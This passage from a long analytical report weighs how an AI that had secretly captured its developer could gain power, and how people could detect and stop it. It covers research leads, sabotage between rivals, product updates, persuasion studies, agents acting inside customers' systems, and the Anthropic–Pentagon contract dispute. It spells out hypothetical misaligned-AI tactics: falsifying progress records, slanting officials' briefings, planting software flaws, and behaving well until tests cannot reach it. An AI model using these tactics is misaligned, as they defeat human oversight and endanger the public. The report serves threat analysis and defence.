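Their best evidence suggests that AI falls short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since said that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. The writers think that fourfold is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

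Their paper came out in September, before METR's assessment. In METR's informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their October productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If a better model caused all of that doubling, it would have to score no more than about five points above the old one for the gain per point to exceed 15%. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that METR has little confidence in that finding.

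### What would turn better AI into force

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all others combined. A developer with the best model would gain this advantage only if its AI used that lead to take control of weapons, networks or industry before rivals caught up, and survived whatever they did in response.

A lead in AI research may not carry over to these fields. Cunningham's team distinguishes narrow capabilities, which improve AI itself, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The team expects acceleration first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. A developer that was years ahead in designing algorithms might be only months ahead in designing missiles, because testing a missile requires building and firing it. But the team also warns that a small gap in technical skill between companies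 could lead to a large gap in power.

A research lead could most obviously outrun rivals and defenders through hacking, which needs software but no factory. In *AI 2027*, defence officials worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Yet in the story American cyberattacks do little serious harm to the Chinese developer DeepCent, because China has moved much of its AI compute to a site without outside connections. Defenders elsewhere could protect themselves by using open-weight models to look for flaws in their own software, if they could also fix the flaws quickly. An air force might do that, but a small water company probably wouldn't.

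Another route is economic growth, which Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and its economy begins to double every year, as the robot economy does in *AI 2027*. If other economies did not grow, it would have about 91% of world output after five years. If they began to grow at the same rate a year later, its share would rise to 40% and stay there. Davidson argues that with enough AI and robots, growth itself may speed up as an economy gets larger. The leader would then grow faster than the others, and its share would keep rising.

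A country could more plausibly use a research lead to outrun rivals and defenders than a company could. A developer's AI would need a government to let it build mines, ports and power stations. It would also need foreign governments to do nothing for years while it built factories.

A rival with nuclear weapons could retaliate even after losing every other contest. Suppose it has eight submarines at sea, and a superior AI gives its enemy a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy would sink all eight only about 66% of the time. Even at 99% each, at least one submarine would survive to fire about 1 time in 13. The rival's chances are worse if the submarines share a weakness, such as a flaw in the system that passes on the order to launch, because an AI that found it could disable them all at once.

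Nuclear retaliation would threaten the AI as well as people, since the AI would still need its data centres and the electricity grid. Nuclear weapons are therefore a strong defence against open conquest by a captured developer, at least until its AI could do without that infrastructure. They are of little use against an AI that the leaders of a nuclear-armed country trust for advice.

### Rivals who act before the lead is too large

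Rivals might act before the leader could defeat them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, a rival that noticed would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think the threat could deter states from making the attempt.

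Sabotage would let a rival catch up only if it stopped the leader for long enough. With the August 2027 figures from *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would have to stop for five months for DeepCent to make up 50 ordinary months. If the leader were only three ordinary months ahead and the rival's multiplier were 1.3, just over two months would be enough. Sabotage therefore works best early, when the rival has the least evidence that it is necessary.

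Rivals and defenders would find a captured developer harder to stop. Its AI would probably run its cyber defences, and its public models might not show how far ahead it was. Fear of sabotage encourages governments to cut data centres off from outside networks, guard them with soldiers and tell foreigners less about what happens there. Those precautions would also protect a misaligned AI.

Rivals could also attack a developer whose AI was safe, because they would be reacting to its lead. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, and the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres. Sabotage might stop one developer's AI from taking over, but it could start a war between nuclear powers.

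### Signs that a lead was widening

The simplest sign that one developer was pulling ahead would be that the top of the rankings stopped changing. Holding first place for a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would be unusual by recent standards. A steadily growing gap in points would be more worrying, even if rivals stayed the same number of months behind. A leader that kept its best models off the market for longer than usual would also deserve attention, though it might only be short of chips to serve customers.

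Better evidence would have to come from inside several companies. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. If an outside body found that the leader was moving at three times its old pace and its closest competitors at one and a half times theirs, and the difference lasted for several months, that would be good reason to expect the lead to widen. The case would be stronger if each new point on the index raised research productivity by more than 15%.

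Such figures depend on records that a captured developer's AI could falsify. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results. But if Anthropic's AI had been misaligned and hiding its progress, it would have helped produce both the company's records and METR's analysis of them.

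## Whether products in daily use could be steered from inside the company

Even without a research lead, a captured developer could reach people outside the company through the products many of them already use every day. In Ngo's scenario, the AI spreads through those customers. How much power this would give it depends on what the products can do to customers and how soon somebody would notice that a product had changed.

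### How one company's change reaches every user

People who use the same chatbot talk to copies of one model, or a few, that run in data centres. When the company replaces the model, users get the new version the next time they ask a question, usually without doing anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small adjustments to the model's training. Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran it through standard tests, had expert staff chat with it, checked it for dangerous behaviour and tried it on a small number of users.

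The company can also change the system prompt, a set of instructions it places before every conversation, which users don't normally see. Rewriting these instructions requires no training, so a change can take effect the same day. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compares how open companies are about their system prompts. In November 2025 Anthropic and xAI published theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their most advanced systems. Anthropic's published text did not cover its API, which other businesses use to build its model into their own software.

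ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that it passed 1 billion in August 2026, and that more people now ask it about health and money. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion in late September, or about one in seven people worldwide. These are the company's own counts, and a weekly user may have asked only one question. Businesses matter more to OpenAI than their numbers suggest. Earlier in 2026, the company said they brought in more than 40% of its revenue, and its coding agent, Codex, had over 2 million weekly users.

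Products like these give a captured developer's AI three kinds of leverage: advice that shapes customers' decisions, actions agents take on customers' systems, and the threat of withdrawing the service.

### Advice that shapes decisions

The best evidence on how well AI changes minds comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the University of Oxford. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

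The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. Randomly chosen members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 points, even though they chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most of the debaters then practised against the AI, which raised their score only to 9.7.

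The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by just under 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner who made more of them.

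The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

One conversation is therefore a weak way to steer anybody, but people use an assistant repeatedly. Suppose the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, and a new conversation each month only restores it to its original size. The monthly proportion left is then

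(1.9 ÷ 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.83,

so the shift would stay between about 10.7 and 12.9 points. It would often be lower if most of the fading happened in the first weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

The experiments may overstate what a captured developer's AI could do, because their AI argued openly for one side. An assistant that wanted to hide its purpose couldn't answer every question with 300 words of argument. The participants were also paid strangers who risked little by changing their minds about a policy or giving away a few pence. The results therefore don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

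Hackenburg and colleagues also consider contests in which both sides have equally good AI. They think power could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. A captured developer's AI might influence such a contest without persuading anyone, by helping one side slightly less well than the other, and the losing side would probably blame its own arguments.

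### Actions on customers' systems

AI agents can act on a customer's behalf, while an AI that only gives advice depends on someone to follow it. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which are always running and can start work without a request. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that each one has its own computer in the cloud and can, with the user's permission, sign in to websites using saved passwords. OpenAI plans to give them email addresses and have them take notes in meetings. Dots connect to more than 10,000 services, including Gmail, Slack and Google Drive, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

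Some of this access stays open after the user has left. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* describes a browser in ChatGPT's work product that has kept users signed in to websites since August 2026. OpenAI says the model never sees the password. But the open session is on OpenAI's computer, and for many purposes it is as useful as the password.

If misaligned AI could direct these agents, it would have access to correspondence, files and code in many organisations at once. It wouldn't have to break in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July, because customers had already given the agents access. Most of this access, such as the ability to order vegetables or rearrange shifts for a restaurant chain, would be of little use for a takeover. The useful access would come from a small number of customers, such as electricity companies, government departments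 and firms whose software runs in thousands of other organisations.

Misuse of agents is also easier to detect than slanted advice. A customer can find a record of an agent opening a file it had no reason to open, whereas a subtly slanted briefing looks much like an honest mistake. An AI that expected to need its customers' trust for years would therefore have good reason to rely on advice and use agents sparingly.

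### The threat of withdrawal

A company that depends on a product will give up something to keep it, and will give up more the longer it would take to manage without it. Suppose a hospital group would lose $1 million a day without its AI and needs 60 days to move to another supplier. Someone who could withdraw the AI could then demand up to $60 million not to. If the group kept a second supplier ready and could switch in two days, the limit would be $2 million.

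Carrying out the threat would also be expensive. Mediasat reports OpenAI's revenue as $10 billion a quarter, so cutting off its business customers would cost it at least $4 billion a quarter, based on their 40% share of revenue earlier in the year. Any developer that did this once would also give its remaining customers a reason to find an alternative.

An AI that had captured its developer couldn't threaten to withdraw the service without revealing itself. The company's executives would have to make the threat, for reasons they found convincing, such as a dispute over price or regulation. Withdrawal therefore looks like the weakest of the three kinds of leverage while the capture remains secret. It could matter more once the capture is known, because the disruption of losing the service would discourage officials from shutting the developer down.

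### Four changes that went out to customers

Two AI companies have already changed a product's behaviour for everyone at once without meaning to, and ordinary software offers two larger precedents.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. All of ChatGPT's users at the time shared one default personality, so the change potentially affected hundreds of millions of people. VentureBeat (2025) reports that users complained widely and that the model had supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it rewrote the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode five or six days after it began.

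OpenAI's checks had missed the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback. It had added a training signal based on users' approval, which probably encouraged the flattery, and it also used their approval as evidence that the update was safe to release. An assistant that told people what they wanted to hear would pass a test based on users' approval whether or not its developer had been captured.

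Someone changed the behaviour of Grok, xAI's chatbot, by altering only its system prompt. xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the modification was unauthorised and was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The version of Grok that answers people on the social network X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed the same day. xAI explained the cause on the night of 15 May, and IT-Online reports that the company updated Grok and promised to publish its prompts.

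According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process. It was the second episode in three months that xAI had blamed on an unauthorised change, after one in February. The company promised stricter reviews and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. These measures make sense against a rogue employee, but if a misaligned AI had taken control of the developer, it would probably help to run them.

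The Texas company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Attackers, probably Russian according to American agencies, hid malicious code in Orion updates that the company released between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded one. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. The *Joint Statement* (2021), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and three partners, counted fewer than ten government agencies among those hacked.

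The attackers spied unnoticed for almost nine months, according to iTnews' *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised*. The operation came to light in December 2020, after the security company FireEye discovered that it was a victim. Krebs on Security (2020) reports that FireEye wouldn't say exactly when it had learned of the intrusion. On 14 December, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or turn off the affected software. The same day, the head of another security firm told Fortune (2020) that customers could still download the tainted update from SolarWinds' website, which SolarWinds denied.

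CrowdStrike makes security software for businesses. Its *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024) says that the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and corrected it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The problem was obvious because the computers crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1% of the total, but it included machines in hospitals and airlines.

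Correcting the update didn't repair the computers that had already received it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* explains that technicians had to go to each machine in person. Ten days later, about 99% of installations of the affected type were running, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). A harmful action by millions of agents could be similarly hard to reverse, since withdrawing the model wouldn't take back the emails they had sent or restore the records they had altered.

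### Many witnesses and few

The three broad changes came to light within hours or days, because so many people saw them. Suppose that each person who meets a changed product has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing and reporting it. A change that reaches 500 million people would still produce about 5,000 reports. If the same change reached only 20 officials, the chance of even one report would be about 0.02%. Officials might be far more alert than the average user, but even if each had a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of them did would be

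1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

SolarWinds is the only one of the four cases in which somebody chose a small number of targets, and it took by far the longest to come to light. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attackers also tried to hide, while OpenAI and CrowdStrike had made mistakes, but a misaligned AI would be trying to hide too.

Even so, a narrow change has to achieve much more per person. A shift of a few points across a whole electorate could decide a close election, but the same shift among 20 officials might decide nothing. Officials also get different advice from colleagues, political opponents and sometimes other AI systems. The AI would have to influence the right officials on the right questions repeatedly, and each attempt would give somebody another chance to notice. If each attempt had an 18% chance of being reported, five independent attempts would have about a 63% chance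 of leading to at least one report.

Once somebody reported a change, all four companies had staff who wanted to know the truth. A captured developer would have such staff too, and they would probably restore the previous version, as OpenAI did. But that version might also be misaligned.

### What customers could do to protect themselves

Customers who keep a second supplier weaken the threat of withdrawal, and they can also use one developer's model to check another's advice. In the persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system that picked out the factual claims in each message and checked them against the web. A ministry could check every important briefing in a similar way, using a model from a different developer. This should work better than trusting readers to spot false claims, which the study's participants could barely do. It wouldn't catch a briefing that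 contained only true facts but left out the most important one.

Business customers can often stay on a fixed, dated version of a model. This would protect them from changes made after that date, but not from a flaw already in the model. It also protects only the part that stays fixed. The modification to Grok changed its instructions, not the model. CrowdStrike's faulty update was a configuration file that went to customers running a range of software versions, and the company sends out such files several times a day. When a fixed model runs on the developer's computers, customers can check that it hasn't changed only by asking it the same questions from time to time and comparing the answers. The surest protection is to run an open-weight model on the customer's own machines, though it would be some months behind the leading models.

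Published instructions help if the company publishes all of them. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the model's tools. After Grok later made antisemitic remarks, Willison found that the sentence xAI blamed didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He thought the company's manual publishing process was clearly inadequate and suggested automating it.

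Records of what agents do are most useful when the customer keeps them. OpenAI gives users of its dots a view of current tasks and a way to stop them, but the view comes from the same company as the agent, and a captured developer's AI might be able to alter both. A bank that logs every visit to its own systems doesn't have to rely on the developer's records. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that OpenAI's agent attaches a digital signature to each request it sends to a website, so the site's owner can recognise the agent and keep a separate record. However, an AI trying to avoid recognition would presumably not sign its requests.

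Finally, customers can limit what agents may touch. An electricity company can keep them off the computers that control its network, a defence that works even if nobody notices anything wrong. OpenAI requires users to confirm each payment that a dot makes, and a company can insist that a person approve any change to its financial records or to the software that runs its machinery. Approval protects customers only if the person reads what she is approving, which is unlikely if the agent asks her 50 times a day. OpenAI turns dots on by default for its Enterprise customers, so a large organisation will have them unless it decides otherwise.

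## Whether government contracts would give the developer power or the state

Governments buy the same AI models as banks and hospitals, but a government also commands the army and the police and can put a supplier out of business. Selling to a government would bring a captured developer closer to physical force than selling to any other customer, but the government would also be the customer best able to stop the developer.

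### How a supplier's AI could steer a state

AI can shape what a state does without anyone giving it authority. Suppose an intelligence analyst receives 5,000 intercepted messages a day and has time to read 40, so a model picks the 40. A military planner asks a model for ways to move a brigade, gets three, and never learns that there was a fourth. A procurement officer asks a model which of two drone makers has the better software, and the answer determines whose AI will fly the drones. The model can influence all three people even if they don't trust it very much, as long as they are short of time.

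The AI could also leave flaws in things it helps to build. Engineers might use it to write control software for a missile, where it could plant a security hole, or to look for holes in a military network, where it could fail to report one. Unlike slanted advice, a flaw stays in place after officials stop consulting the AI. In AI Futures Project's story of the ambitious chief executive, Agent-5 uses both methods on the same government.

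### What the American government has bought

The best public record of such purchases is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts and decided one half of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, arranged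 to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

The Pentagon had alternatives from the start. That summer the same office made awards with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI. GenAI.mil, the military's generative AI platform for its own staff, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini.

Anthropic's rules allowed defence customers to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. According to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the department has used Claude in connection with various military operations since 2024. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using AI tools in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions,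 but this does not establish whether people or AI drew up the options.

A developer has less access to a classified copy of its model than to a product it runs on its own computers, such as ChatGPT. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test without Anthropic's supervision before putting it into use. This prevents some of what a captured developer's AI might do to ordinary customers, such as rewriting the system prompt overnight or threatening to withdraw the service in the middle of a war. Anything hostile would have to be in the model when it was delivered. But if the AI that captured the developer had also trained the delivered model, the copy on the classified network might share its goals and need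 no instructions from outside.

### The dispute over two limits

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

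The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, reports that press coverage in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, later presented the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere in combat. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

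Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The second threat is hard to reconcile with the first, because it implies that the government needs a product the first treats as too dangerous to keep.

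Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave heavier users such as the Pentagon six months to comply. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and went further, writing that no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

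### How quickly agencies could stop

Civilian agencies dropped Claude almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day, and the General Services Administration suspended it from the platform that offers AI to other agencies. The Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security blocked it with firewalls, and the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons ordered a pause in work that used Anthropic's AI.

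The military took much longer. On 5 March its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the department's deadline for ending all work involving the company, seven months after Hegseth's post. These deadlines are only a rough guide to how much the department depended on Anthropic, because an organisation of that size takes a long time to change any software. Still, the heaviest user planned to take months to remove the products, and an official who discovered that a model was hostile would want it removed within hours.

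Contractors had a harder problem, because Claude had already helped to write products they had sold. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about products that contained Anthropic-assisted work. One of Anthropic's partners did switch to a competitor's model to keep a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, but switching models doesn't remove code that Claude has already written. The government's lawyers conceded that under the first of the Pentagon's two legal orders, a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to a note from the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The designation itself did not forbid this, though the Pentagon could do so separately.

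### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court. The California case concerned a 2010 provision for national security systems, which defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the government's measures, and on 27 August she ruled them unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given no good reason to expect sabotage. She wrote that the government could choose another supplier but couldn't punish Anthropic for its views.

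The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interference with military supplies during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

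The 2018 law covers what "any person" might do to sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, though he accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his reasoning that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on two pieces of evidence, the disputed operation and Claude's refusal of some requests from researchers at one agency. The evidence looks thinner in Lin's account, in which the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic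 had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being named a threat to national security.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
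| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
| Position in November 2026 | Designation permanently blocked | Exclusion in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and Anthropic's request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three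 major cases since 2018.

### Who had the upper hand

The state was clearly stronger in an open dispute. Anthropic had one of the best models in the world, a Top Secret clearance and satisfied government customers, but it couldn't make the Pentagon accept two limits. It also had no technical means of enforcing them once it had handed the model over.

The state's power came mostly from its hold over other companies. Anthropic's award was worth at most $200 million over two years, which a large developer could do without. But the company told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the whole award. Over a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no legal basis, as the government later conceded, but several law firms had already told clients they might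 do best to reconsider working with the company. A government willing to act first and argue in court later could frighten off a captured developer's customers within days.

Anthropic's best defence was the law, because the courts limited what the state could do. A captured developer would have the same rights and the same lawyers. In March, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after the suit was filed. If officials acted against a captured developer on a well-founded suspicion that they couldn't yet prove, a judge might stop them for the same reasons. The Washington ruling would help the officials, since it lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier without proving that the supplier has any ill will, but it covers only the Pentagon's purchases and wouldn't let anyone switch off the developer's data centres.

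The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use instead, could make things worse. Using it to force a developer to supply its model without limits would put the state in command of the company. If the model were misaligned, the state would be forcing the company to install misaligned AI in the state's own armed forces.

### Whether the state would notice a hidden purpose

Anthropic's aims were public, because it had written its two limits into a contract and its chief executive had defended them in the press. A captured developer's AI, however, would hide its purposes, and in the lawsuit the government could say little about detecting them.

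In his original memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Claude was a "black box" and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a battle. The government later gave up the claim that Anthropic could reach a model already in use. Its lawyers argued instead that the company might secretly change a model before delivery to make it follow Anthropic's moral views. This was the government's most serious argument, because it is very close to what a captured developer's AI might do. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. Lin noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, and she took this as a reason not to single out Anthropic. She was right as a matter of law, but for anyone worried about capture, it means that the same weakness applies to every developer the Pentagon buys from.

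Testing before use is the obvious safeguard, and it catches the wrong kind of fault. Suppose a delivered model behaves badly in only one situation in a million, and testers try 100,000 prompts chosen at random. The chance that they see the bad behaviour even once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Testers would need about 3 million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts. But if a model refused one request in a thousand, the refusals would appear almost at once, which is roughly how those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came to light. A misaligned AI could also be harder to catch than one that misbehaved at random, because it could save its bad behaviour for situations that testers can't easily imitate, such as a real order to launch.

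Replacing models often gives testers more chances to find a hidden purpose, but also more work. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas said at the hearing in May that AI would be totally different in three months. If the model were replaced every three months, a two-year contract would involve about eight models. If each round of tests independently had a 10% chance of exposing a hidden purpose, the chance over all eight would be about 57%. But if the Pentagon ran much the same tests each time, eight rounds would be little better than one.

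Security vetting wouldn't reveal a disloyal model, since it looks mainly at a company's owners, managers and premises. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concerns about Anthropic before their dispute became public. There was probably nothing to find, but the records would have looked the same if the company's staff had been loyal and its model disloyal.

### The supplier that agrees to everything

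Officials came to distrust Anthropic because it refused their terms. An AI that had captured its developer and wanted to get into the armed forces would have good reason to avoid such a quarrel. It would help the company's lawyers draft an agreement to all lawful uses, make sure the model refused nothing that officials asked for, and let a more scrupulous competitor be blamed for objecting. Hegseth told Anthropic that its rivals had never raised its concerns, and he meant this as praise for them. Those rivals may well have agreed for ordinary commercial or patriotic reasons, but officials cannot tell from agreement alone whether a developer is loyal, greedy or captured.

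The two limits also matter for the third of the four steps to takeover, in which influence becomes power over physical force. An AI that can't choose targets has to work through a human who can refuse. If the Pentagon insists on the right to use a model in weapons that fire without human approval, and excludes suppliers who object, it removes one obstacle to takeover by a misaligned AI. Anthropic objected on grounds of reliability, but its limit on such weapons would also have helped guard against takeover.

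However, the Pentagon's reasons for wanting control would also make it a difficult target. Military commanders dislike depending on anyone outside the chain of command, and Michael celebrated the September ruling as proof that no private company would insert its opinions into that chain. The Pentagon reacted strongly to one question from an executive, so it would presumably react to evidence of sabotage too, but that evidence would be difficult to get.

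### Giving up a supplier with no equal

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he could replace it. In spring 2026 several developers had models of similar quality, so giving up Claude meant using a model that was slightly worse or would soon be as good.

A government would lose much more by excluding a developer that had pulled far ahead. If the next-best supplier were as far behind as DeepCent is in *AI 2027*, a defence secretary who excluded the leader would leave his forces with AI that was four years out of date at the ordinary pace of research, while a foreign enemy might be close behind the leader. In that scenario, the White House's oversight committee votes to keep using the suspect model for much the same reason.

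The government's behaviour in 2026 hints at the same pull. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract to say that they were "very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it first for defensive work. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies, and by 17 April Amodei was discussing collaboration with the White House. News reports at the time indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Lin took this as evidence that the government had never really feared sabotage, and she was probably right. If so, the episode shows how quickly officials came back for a better model, but not whether they would give up an indispensable one that they did fear.

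The Pentagon has reduced this risk by buying from several companies, but a second supplier helps only if agencies have practised switching to it. Agencies that learned in a weekend which of their systems relied on Claude now have a list of those systems, and most governments have no such list.

### The White House accord

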